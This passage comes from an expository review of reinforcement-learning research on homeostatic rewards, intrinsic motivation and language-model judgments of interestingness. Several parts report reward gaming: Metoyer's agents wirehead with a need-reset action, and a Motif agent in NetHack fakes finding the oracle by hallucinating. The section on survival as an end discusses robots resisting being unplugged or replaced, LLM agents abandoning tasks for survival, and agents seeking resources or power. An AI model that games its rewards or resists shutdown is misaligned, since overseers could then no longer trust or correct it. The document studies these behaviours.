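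Keramati and Gutkin allow more general distance measures, in which doubling a deviation can more than double the drive. With such a measure, the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and the animal prefers frequent small deviations to rare large ones.

They then prove that seeking this reward amounts to seeking stability. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives, the return is

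(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by making the discounted sum of its later drives as small as possible.

The proof requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 5 to 0 and stays there, while another's rises from 5 to 20, stays at 20 for a step and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both animals receive a total reward of 5, although the second may have come close to dying. With γ at 0.9, the first receives 5 and the second only 1.2. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is a reason for animals to discount future rewards.

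Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this reward is related to potential-based bonuses, which leave the best behaviour unchanged. With −D as the potential, the bonus is D before − γ × D after. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ, which is the same as adding a penalty of (1 − γ)D for every step that ends out of balance. That small penalty makes the agent prefer stability. Agents that minimise surprise reach stability in a different way. As Kiefer explains, their models treat departures from the set point as surprising.

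A homeostatic reward can also teach an agent to prepare for a disturbance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, rats received a daily injection of alcohol shortly after a warning signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days they learned to warm themselves at the signal, and the drop gradually disappeared. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same. Warming up early temporarily moves the body away from its set point, so it is a means to greater stability later.

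### Why stability is not the same as survival

Keramati and Gutkin's proof compares only paths that end at the set point, so it doesn't cover death. Suppose death stops the rewards. An agent already at its set point has a D₀ of zero, so by the formula above its return can't exceed zero, however long it lives, and any later disturbance makes the return negative. The agent therefore loses nothing by walking off a cliff while well fed, though it would lose reward by starving, because its drive would rise before it died. To make the agent avoid sudden death, the designer has to add a penalty for dying or count death as a large deviation from the set point.

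Gradual dangers are easier for an agent to handle than sudden ones, such as a cliff, because it is punished before it reaches them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units away, because it received a punishment for each step in the wrong direction and became less likely to repeat that step.

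### Robots and simulated agents with needs

Well before this proof, Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, proposed a framework for robots with several drives that may conflict. As Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) explain in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, each drive has an internal level that rises when the robot consumes the right resource and falls slightly with every other action. The drive's weight depends on its current level and on a priority that the robot can adjust as it learns, for example by giving more weight to resources that are harder to find.

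A robot that rarely finds a charger would therefore start looking for one earlier. A robot that needed energy for some other goal should also start looking earlier, but it would consider how much energy that goal required as well. Konidaris and Barto's robot seeks energy whether or not it has another goal that requires energy.

Some researchers hope that a need to stay alive could replace the other intrinsic rewards. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) object that a designer who rewards novelty has already decided that novelty is good. They propose a "mortal agent" with only a homeostatic reward and a memory that lets it learn how to learn. They expect it to develop curiosity and a model of the world because these help it stay alive. This would be good evidence for instrumental convergence, since the agent would seek information without being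 rewarded for it. They haven't yet run the experiment.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can enter states from which they never recover, whereas ordinary training restarts an agent after it fails. The researchers argue that to avoid such states for a long time in an unpredictable world, an agent would need control over its surroundings, which they measure as empowerment. Because other agents can increase or reduce that control, it would also have a reason to keep helpful ones alive. The researchers suggest that vulnerable agents could therefore be more trustworthy.

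*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tests whether vulnerable agents help each other. In the simplest environment, one agent can eat food or pass it to a partner that can't get any for itself. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. An agent with a reward based only on its own energy rarely passed food, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. When the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, the agent learned to keep both fed.

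The partner's starvation also ended the episode for the agent with the food. An agent with the goal of staying in operation would have had a reason to prevent the starvation, but the homeostatic reward gave this agent no such reason. The same kind of reward gives a well-fed agent no reason to avoid a cliff.

In another of their environments, both agents could move around and gather food, but hunger or an accident could leave either of them unable to move until the other fed it. Each agent might therefore have benefited from keeping the other alive, yet they didn't help each other unless the researchers linked their drives. This counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care. However, each agent had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step, so the benefit of helping may have been too small or distant for them to learn. In a later paper, *Homeostatic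 Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man found that an agent could learn to infer its partner's needs from outward signs, but it helped only if those needs affected its own drive.

### An agent that can satisfy its own needs

All these agents have to find or share food to change their energy levels. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tests what happens when an agent can reset its needs directly.

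The main task was a small grid world called DoorKey, in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays between 0.1 and 1, with more for finishing sooner. Metoyer added a homeostatic reward for three needs:

- **Exploring**, which falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode.
- **Grasping**, which falls to zero when it picks something up.
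- **Opening**, which falls to zero when it locks, unlocks, opens or closes a door.

Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and stays between 0 and 1. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the return from relieving needs is the starting drive minus terms that are never negative, so it can't exceed 0.75 per episode, even if a policy repeatedly lets the needs grow and then relieves them.

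Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. This is a form of wireheading, because the agent can relieve its needs without exploring, grasping or opening anything.

Metoyer trained agents with and without the reset action, running each version 20 times under each of four combinations of settings. Agents learned to solve the task in 2 of the 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of the 80 without it. In a second task, which involved finding a key, unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and all 20 without it.

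Reaching the goal was still optimal when the agent had the reset action. An agent that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0.75, while Metoyer found DoorKey solutions using the reset action that returned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best of these used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal.

The trained agents instead behaved almost randomly. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them. In most settings, they pressed the reset button more often than agents for which it did nothing. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they earned 93–96% of the maximum reward available from their needs but hardly any from the task.

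Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low without any skill. It would then gain little more reward by reducing its needs further, and it would reach the goal too rarely to learn much from the task reward. Consistent with this, 79 of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, but few showed any sign of having learned how to reach it before they failed.

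### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer also charged the agent for each use of the reset, in one of the four DoorKey settings.

| Price per reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

In a simplified version of the grid, a perfect planner would stop using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeded about 0.011. The trained agents also changed their behaviour at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, though Metoyer had predicted that most would still fail at 0.1.

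In the same setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward therefore helped when the agent could get it only by acting in the world, but hurt when the agent could satisfy its needs without doing so. Most of the benefit probably came from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps in the task. Making the needs grow back faster did not help agents learn sooner.

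The study used two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. One setting encourages random behaviour, so a different value might have prevented the failure. The reset was always within reach, which may not be true of a real system's reward channel. Metoyer checked only after the experiments that solving the task was optimal, and the check assumed an agent that could see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only part of it. Nine of the 23 preregistered hypotheses were unsupported.

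### Survival as an end and as a means

Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to stop the engineer from unplugging it if it had no more games to play and no other use for its time. A robot that got a bonus for every step it stayed alive would still have the same reason to resist after its last game.

The two robots would also respond differently to being replaced. The chess robot, like Bostrom's agents, needs only its goal to last, so it should be willing to hand over to a stronger player that shares that goal. A robot that receives its bonus only while its own body is running should refuse, no matter how many more games its successor would win.

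Homeostatic rewards also differ from instrumental self-preservation in that they protect only the variables the designer has listed, and only as far as the gauges are accurate. A robot rewarded for its battery reading benefits from a gauge that wrongly shows a full battery, but a robot that needs to keep working for some other purpose does not. Keramati and Gutkin describe something similar in animals, which will work for saccharin although it contains no calories. They suggest that animals use taste to estimate a food's effect on the body before that effect is known, and that saccharin's sweetness leads them to overestimate it.

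Agents can also put survival before a task even when nobody has designed a reward for survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), researchers told language models in a simulated world to fetch treasure, and some models gave up the task when it put their survival at risk. This differs somewhat from what Omohundro predicted, because an agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by surviving without it. The models may have picked up a general preference for survival from human writing, or they may have been playing a character in a game. The researchers suggest that some models treated the danger as real and others as part of a strategic game.

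### Whether satiable rewards are safer

Metoyer cites a proposal by Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö that homeostatic goals are safer because they give an agent less reason to take extreme actions. Suppose a robot can get a reward of at most 1 for meeting its energy needs and already has a 99% chance of getting it. A second charger, a guard or a stockpile of batteries can add at most 0.01 to its expected reward, so any penalty above 0.01 would deter it. A robot rewarded for every unit of energy it collects would have no such limit on what it could gain.

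Metoyer compared a homeostatic reward with a bonus that gave the agent a fixed amount each time it picked something up. The agent learned to exploit the fixed bonus in all 20 runs, picking up objects about 300 times per episode. It did not learn to do this in any run with the homeostatic reward and the same learning settings. Under another setting, however, agents with fast-growing needs often dropped and picked up the key repeatedly, although they received less reward for this than for solving the task.

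A limit on reward also doesn't remove the reason to acquire more resources. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for meeting its needs, and a second charger raises its chance of meeting them from 99% to 99.9%. The charger adds 0.009 to the robot's expected reward, so the robot should take it if getting it lowers expected reward by less than that. Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips, keeps using resources for the same reason. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right that staying alive for a long time requires control over the surroundings, an agent with modest needs could still seek a great deal of power when power is easy to gain.

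Metoyer's results show a different weakness, because the agents failed at a task that their reward favoured. This was harmless in a grid world but would matter in a robot meant to look after someone. A better planner would have used the reset once or twice and completed the task. In the simplified grid, having the reset was worth less than 0.05 to a perfect planner, so it would have had little reason to resist someone taking the reset away.

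## Experiments where a foundation model judges what is interesting

Metoyer chose the agents' three needs. Rewards for novelty and learning progress don't require a designer to list needs, but they also don't depend on whether a skill is useful. For example, a kitchen robot could keep rearranging cutlery. Six different pieces can lie in a row in 720 orders, and each order could count as a new sight or a new skill to master.

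*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example and argues that simple formulas for interestingness always have faults like this. It proposes asking a *foundation model* what is interesting. A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad range of data, such as a language model trained on text from the internet. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may be able to predict what would interest them.

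### Choosing what to practise

OMNI adds a language model's judgment to the learning-progress method that Kanitscheider and colleagues used in Minecraft:

1. The system gives each task a weight based on the agent's learning progress.
2. A language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next.
3. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
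4. The agent practises tasks in proportion to their weights and receives a reward of 1 for completing one, however interesting it is.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. They used 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. If the agent made equal progress on all 105 achievable tasks and was guided only by learning progress, it would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting ones. With a perfect filter for interesting tasks, it would spend 99%.

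They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each of one to five instructions. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 |

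The language model did almost as well as an ideal judge that the researchers designed for comparison. This shows that the model could reproduce their idea of what was interesting, but the experiment didn't test whether other people would share that idea.

Their labels also conflict with the convergent goal of acquiring resources. Someone who wanted wood as a means to other things would usually prefer ten pieces to one, but Zhang and colleagues treated collecting ten as a boring variation on collecting one. They also removed the need to fight enemies or find food, so the Crafter results provide no evidence about survival.

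In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed new ones, such as slicing a potato with a knife. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%. When the system generated tasks at random instead, the agent learned 2 tasks with learning progress and none without it. Many of the random tasks were too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped as much by proposing easier tasks as by proposing more interesting ones.

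### Inventing new environments

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models create the surroundings as well as the task. Their system works in a loop:

1. A model reads some earlier tasks, including ones the agent failed, and proposes a new task that should be interesting and of suitable difficulty.
2. A model writes code for a physics simulator that specifies the objects, the reward and a test for success.
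3. A model compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on a similar one.
5. If the robot fails, the system revises the environment and tries again a limited number of times. It then archives the task as a success or a failure.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed 6. In a study with 50 participants, the automatic test for success agreed with people's judgments 72.7% of the time, so some recorded successes may have been wrong.

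The system produced a more varied set of tasks than a version that wasn't asked for interesting ones. It also did better on a measure of how many new, interesting tasks the robot solved. However, a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this measure favoured the system, which had used such a model to choose its tasks.

### Rewarding suggested goals

In both of these systems, the foundation model helps decide what the agent practises. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a model's suggestions to decide what the agent gets a reward for. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

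1. A program describes what the agent can see, what it is carrying and whether it is, for example, hungry.
2. A language model suggests goals, such as chopping a nearby tree.
3. A second program describes what the agent does next.
4. Another model measures how similar this description is to each suggested goal. If the closest match is similar enough, the agent receives a reward equal to the similarity, but only once per goal in each episode.

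Du and colleagues tested ELLM in a version of Crafter with 260 possible actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. Without any task reward, the ELLM agent unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than 3, and one rewarded for a hand-written list of sensible goals unlocked about 9. Du and colleagues then used the trained agents to guide exploration on seven new tasks. Only ELLM made some progress on all of them.

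About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. The suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs for mining stone, so the agent got no reward for learning that step. The examples in the prompt included 6 of the 10 sensible goals that earned the agent a reward, so the researchers supplied some of the common sense themselves. But a prompt with only two example goals worked about as well.

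### Rewarding preferred events

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) turned a language model's preferences between events into a reward. It used NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game often displays a short message, such as "The door opens."

1. The researchers collected messages from games played by earlier agents and formed 500,000 pairs.
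2. For each pair, the language model Llama 2 chose the message that suggested better play, or neither.
3. They trained a second model to give each message a score r that fitted these choices. The predicted chance of preferring message a to message b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), so a message that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time.
4. They set the reward for messages in the lower half of the scores to zero. They divided the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second appearance of a message therefore earns an eighth as much as the first.

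An agent trained only with this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained with both scored higher still. In two tasks that required going several levels down, agents trained with Motif often succeeded, while agents trained with only the task reward or with random network distillation never did.

The most difficult task was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive until it met a yellow mould, then kill the mould and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking and waited for the hallucinations to make that monster look like the oracle. The check for success was based only on what appeared on the screen, so the agent received the reward.

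This is a form of wireheading, and an agent trained on only the task reward didn't discover it. Motif had encouraged the agent to survive and fight, and those skills also helped it cheat. When Klissarov and colleagues slightly reworded the prompt for the language model, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle instead.

### When the task is already known

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used a foundation model's judgment to search for solutions to known tasks, without training the agent. It adapted Go-Explore, which saves states an agent has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. In the original method, the designer wrote rules for choosing which states to return to, and the agent explored with random actions. In the adapted version, GPT-4 chose the state to return to, selected the actions to try from it, and decided which new states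 to save.

The table shows the effect of removing each of these choices. The tasks were an arithmetic puzzle, placing one object next to another in BabyAI, and a text game about cooking.

| Version | Arithmetic | BabyAI | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three choices | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
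| Original method, favouring rarely visited states | 38% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4's choice of actions made the biggest difference, but its judgment of states also helped, especially in the two longer tasks. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a new state was relevant to the task or could be a stepping stone to further discoveries. This criterion is much closer than a novelty bonus to seeking information as a means to an end, because it gives little reason to archive a new state that doesn't help with the task.

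A foundation model can also write a reward without judging what is worth doing. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's code, and asked for a reward function. The system trained a robot with each of 16 candidate rewards, scored the results with a measure of success that the researchers supplied, and asked GPT-4 to improve the best one. It repeated this for five rounds. The resulting rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

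In Eureka, one reward for turning an object in a robot hand included a bonus for keeping the fingertips close to the object. Staying close helps the hand turn the object, so GPT-4 had rewarded the robot for pursuing an instrumental goal. But staying close is useful for only a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers kept a reward only if it improved performance on the task they had specified. Eureka is therefore evidence that language models can identify useful means, but not evidence of which goals they would choose without a task.

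### What counts as interesting

These systems don't ask foundation models the same question, so their judgments stand for different things.

| Method | What the model has to judge | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Which tasks would add an interestingly different skill | Competence |
| ELLM | What a player should do in this situation | Behaviour that people consider useful |
| Motif | Which message suggests better play | Success in the game |
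| Intelligent Go-Explore | Whether a new state is relevant or could lead further | Information useful for the task |

The distinction is explicit in a later system for NetHack, described in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024). One prompt asks whether a message is helpful for solving the game and specifies that "helpful" doesn't mean informative for the player's decisions. The designers therefore wanted a judgment of progress and deliberately excluded the value of information.

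*SENSEI* (2025) combines human ideas of what is interesting with a search for information. A model that can interpret images guides exploration, and the agent learns to predict how interesting a state will be. The agent heads for states it expects to be interesting, then branches out to situations where it is uncertain. It can therefore ignore unfamiliar but dull places while still having a reason to learn.

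The designers of these systems assume that the model's judgment matches people's, but they seldom check this against what people choose. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) checked it for mathematics, using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs whose contributors list the main results in each file. A language model rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. Gangloff then took pairs of theorems from the same area, one listed as a main result and one not, and measured how often the listed theorem ranked higher, which would be 50% by chance.

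| Basis for the ranking | Listed theorem ranked higher |
|---|---|
| How later proofs use the theorem | 58% |
| Language model that reads the statement | 76% |
| Measurements of the statement and proof | 78% |
| The same measurements and the language model | 81% |

The language model did well, but later use poorly predicted what contributors singled out. Adding later use to the measurements of the statement and proof made no difference. An important theorem may be the last result in a line of work, and hundreds of proofs may rely on a lemma that nobody finds exciting. So even a model that perfectly predicted what mathematicians find interesting might be bad at finding results that are useful as means to further results.

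*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a search for programs that score how interesting new mathematical objects are. The method uses these scores as an intrinsic reward and favors programs that lead to more task reward in the long run. Interest therefore has instrumental value by design, but only for the task reward that the researchers chose.

### Which human goals come with the judgment

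Human writing describes people pursuing wealth, status and survival, as well as knowledge and skill, so a model trained on it might reward an agent for pursuing any of these. Du and colleagues partly intended this, since they wanted ELLM to prefer goals that people care about, such as drinking water rather than walking into lava.

Klissarov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they ranked the messages their reward model scored highest. Several of the top messages were about opening doors, finding hidden passages or moving a boulder out of the way. Others were about killing monsters, going downstairs, seeing a dagger, feeling healthy and picking up gold. The prompt had given killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples of good play, so their high scores may simply reflect the prompt. It didn't mention doors or hidden passages, so those messages are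 better evidence that the model rewarded access and exploration without being told to.

The model's judgements also favoured equipment. When the researchers removed the division by N³, agents looped endlessly, trying to get armour and weapons that their available actions didn't allow them to use. Good players collect equipment because it improves their abilities, but Motif rewarded agents for messages about equipment even when the equipment was useless to them.

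The evidence about survival is weaker. Agents trained only on Motif's reward lived longer than those trained on the game score, and Klissarov and colleagues describe their behaviour as tailored for survival. But Motif sets low reward values to zero, and most of the remaining rewards are probably positive. This would give an agent a reason to stay alive even if the language model's preferences did not favour survival.

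Motif also took from the language model an apparent preference for sparing pets, which isn't on Omohundro's or Bostrom's lists. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the game score killed the pet in 99.4% of games, while those trained only with Motif's reward killed it in 33.4%, although the rate varied widely between training runs. When the researchers changed the prompt to favour combat, messages about attacking the pet rose in the ranking.

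Prompts had a similar effect on the pursuit of wealth. An agent whose reward came from a prompt favouring gold collected 106% more gold than one whose prompt gave no hints about the game. The gold prompt also raised the ranking of the message "The door resists!", which appears when the player fails to open a door. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model predicted gold behind doors. The agent then received a reward for trying a door whether or not it led to gold.

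None of these papers tested whether the models prefer resources for their own sake. Gold adds to the score in NetHack, so a preference for it could be purely instrumental, even without a hint in the prompt. They also didn't test whether the models prefer to have higher status than other agents.

A better test would give the model no task and describe a world in which money can't buy anything or add to a score. Researchers could ask the model to choose between situations that differ only in how much money the agent has, then train an agent on those choices. If the agent collected money it could never use, training on the model's choices would have made it pursue wealth for its own sake.

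## Evidence from behaviour records and automated reward search

Every reward described so far is one that a designer expected to be useful. Two other methods depend less on the designer's judgement. In the first, researchers record how agents with different rewards behave, then measure how much information and control each agent had. In the second, a computer tries thousands of reward functions to find which one leads a learning agent to do best by a separate measure.

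### Measuring agents after the fact

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, analysed recordings of more than 2 billion time steps from three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a wood-collecting task in Minecraft. Seven agents played each Atari game and five played Minecraft, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned only from the game's reward. The rest used Pathak's curiosity module or random network distillation, with or without the game's reward.

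The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that they could count how often each image occurred. They then calculated three measures for each agent:

- **Input entropy** measures how widely the agent spread its time over different images.
- **Information gain** measures how much the agent's experience reveals about which image follows each combination of image and action.
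- **Empowerment** measures the agent's influence over the next image, based on the actions it took and not on those it could have taken.

They also compared each agent with human players, dividing the number of images that both had seen by the number that either had seen.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
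| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The game's reward had a correlation of 0.67 with similarity to human play, lower than the correlations for input entropy and information gain.

Input entropy and information gain were almost the same measure here, with a correlation of 0.95, partly because the games are nearly deterministic. More than 80% of the combinations of image and action led to only one next image, so Matusch and colleagues counted each transition once, however often it occurred. An agent that sees more images usually sees more transitions, which raises both measures. However, this version of information gain would keep rising in front of a television showing static, because each new pattern would count as a new transition. The correlation therefore doesn't show that seeking novelty and seeking information are equivalent in general. Information gain's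 correlation with the game's reward also depended heavily on the formula, changing from 0.49 to −0.44 when the researchers used the raw number of transitions instead.

Empowerment had a correlation of only 0.66 with input entropy and 0.55 with information gain. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment, but its input entropy was only about half that of the curious agents. Almost every action in that game visibly moves the paddle, so an agent that presses every button equally often has a lot of influence over the next image.

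### What the correlations leave open

The correlations within each game come from only five or seven agents, and Matusch and colleagues say they are not statistically significant. With so few agents, a single unusual one can produce most of a correlation. In Minecraft, for example, input entropy had a correlation of 0.98 with the game's reward, but one of the five agents did nothing and scored lowest on both. Among the other four, the agent with the highest reward had the lowest input entropy. In Montezuma's Revenge, none of the three measures had a correlation above 0.19 with the game's reward.

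Combining the games gives 26 pairs, but these come from the same seven agents, four of which had a curiosity reward. The measure of similarity to human play also favours agents that explore, since an agent that sees very few images can't share many with a human player. The correlation for input entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.77 with another measure, which accounts for how often each image occurred.

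The agent that learned only from the game's reward is the most relevant to instrumental goals, because anything else it acquired was a means to a higher score or a side effect of getting one. It earned no more than the random agent in Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, so the table compares the two agents only in the games it learned to play.

| Game and measure | Random agent | Agent with only the game's reward |
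|---|---|---|
| Breakout, information gain | 0.020 | 0.277 |
| Breakout, empowerment | 0.404 | 0.348 |
| Seaquest, information gain | 0.221 | 0.194 |
| Seaquest, empowerment | 0.611 | 0.866 |

Learning to play Breakout gave the agent much more information but slightly less empowerment. Learning to play Seaquest did the reverse. This is weak evidence because there was only one agent per game, but it doesn't suggest that an agent needs more of both regardless of its task.

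### The optimal reward problem

Correlations also can't show what would happen if an agent had a different reward. To find out, researchers have to train agents with many different rewards and compare the results.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set this up as a model of evolution. They distinguished the reward, which an agent learns from, from its *fitness*, a separate score for its whole life. Their program tested each candidate reward r as follows:

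1. It drew an environment at random from a given set.
2. A new agent spent its lifetime in that environment, learning to increase r.
3. The program calculated the agent's fitness, F.
4. It repeated this with other environments and averaged the results.

The optimal reward is then

r\* = the r that maximises the average of F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r).

The candidates include rewards given only for what raises fitness, so the optimal reward is by definition at least as good as any of these. The important questions are whether a different reward does better and what it is given for.

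In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. Every one that beat the best reward based only on fitness included a penalty for thirst, although drinking didn't directly raise fitness.

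The search made avoiding thirst, a means to eating, into an end in itself, but the agent did well only if the penalty for thirst was about the right size. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a difference of 0.04. Agents with some of the other rewards were thirsty less often but didn't eat enough, because those rewards made avoiding thirst too valuable.

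In a second experiment, two boxes held food that escaped soon after a box was opened, so the agent had to open a closed box and eat at once. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box better than doing nothing, even without food. Agents with this reward learned to find and open the boxes while they were empty, so they were ready when the food appeared.

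The corners that contained the food, water or boxes varied between environments, and the reward functions could not refer to location, so each agent had to learn where to go. Barto draws the general lesson that evolution can build in a reward for something that stays useful over many generations, but an animal has to learn about anything that changes from one generation to the next.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

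Neither experiment offered a reward for novelty. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later included one in a world with three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it. The candidate rewards had the form

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c),

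where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. A positive b therefore rewards the agent for doing things it hasn't done recently.

The best reward had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. Agents with this reward ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps, while agents that acted at random ate 61 and agents rewarded only for eating ate about 1. The agents rewarded only for eating did badly because they planned as if only what they could currently see mattered. They expected worms where they had found them before, and most got stuck. The novelty term in the best reward made agents search the corridors systematically.

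The agent needed this bonus for its whole life, since there was always another worm to find. Singh and colleagues point out that the potential-based bonuses described earlier would not have helped, because they leave the best policy unchanged. The agent's model was wrong, so the policy that looked best for eating worms under that model was a bad one.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that such rewards mainly serve to make up for an agent's limits. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that couldn't plan at all gained nothing from the novelty term. An agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, so it did best with a reward only for eating. The novelty term helped agents between these extremes, in some cases at least as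 much as planning two steps further ahead.

Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues produced the opposite of a curiosity reward. The agent's world had a dark room with two positions it couldn't tell apart, so its predictions there were often wrong. They searched over combinations of three reward terms, for eating, for errors in the agent's model, and for actions it had rarely tried. The best reward gave these terms weights of 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047. Because of the large penalty for errors, the agent learned to avoid the dark room and take a longer route. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the best possible rate of about 0.0903, while an agent rewarded only for eating ate 0.0138.

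The reward still included a small bonus for rarely tried actions. Without it, the agent might have avoided everything it hadn't yet learned to predict. The bonus faded as the agent gained experience. For Pathak's agent, prediction error was a sign of something to learn, whereas for this one it marked a place that its model could not represent. The same reward, with rounded weights, also worked well in a world where a fan blew the agent off course.

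### Learned rewards

Exhaustive search is practical only for simple rewards. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead used a neural network as the reward function. At each step, the network takes in the agent's lifetime history so far, including the task rewards, and outputs a reward. The agent learns only from this reward. Training adjusts the network to increase the total task reward over the agent's lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a new agent that has no skills, so only the reward network carries knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

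In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for 200 attempts, then moved when a new agent started. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until the agent found the goal, and then for going straight there. Rewards based on visit counts or prediction error kept drawing the agent away from a goal it had already found.

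Another test shows how closely a learned reward can follow the value of information. An agent could go to one of three objects, whose values were fixed for its lifetime:

- A was worth between −1 and 1.
- B was worth between −0.5 and 0.
- C was worth between 0 and 0.5.

An agent that always chooses C gets an average reward of 0.25 per episode. If it knows the values of A and C and chooses the better one, it gets about 0.40. Trying A once gives up 0.25 on average, which the agent recovers within two more episodes by using what it learned. But B can never be worth more than C, so learning its exact value is useless. The learned reward encouraged the agent to try A and C, discouraged it from trying B, and then favoured whichever of A and C was better. A standard reward for information gain would also have encouraged the agent to learn B's value.

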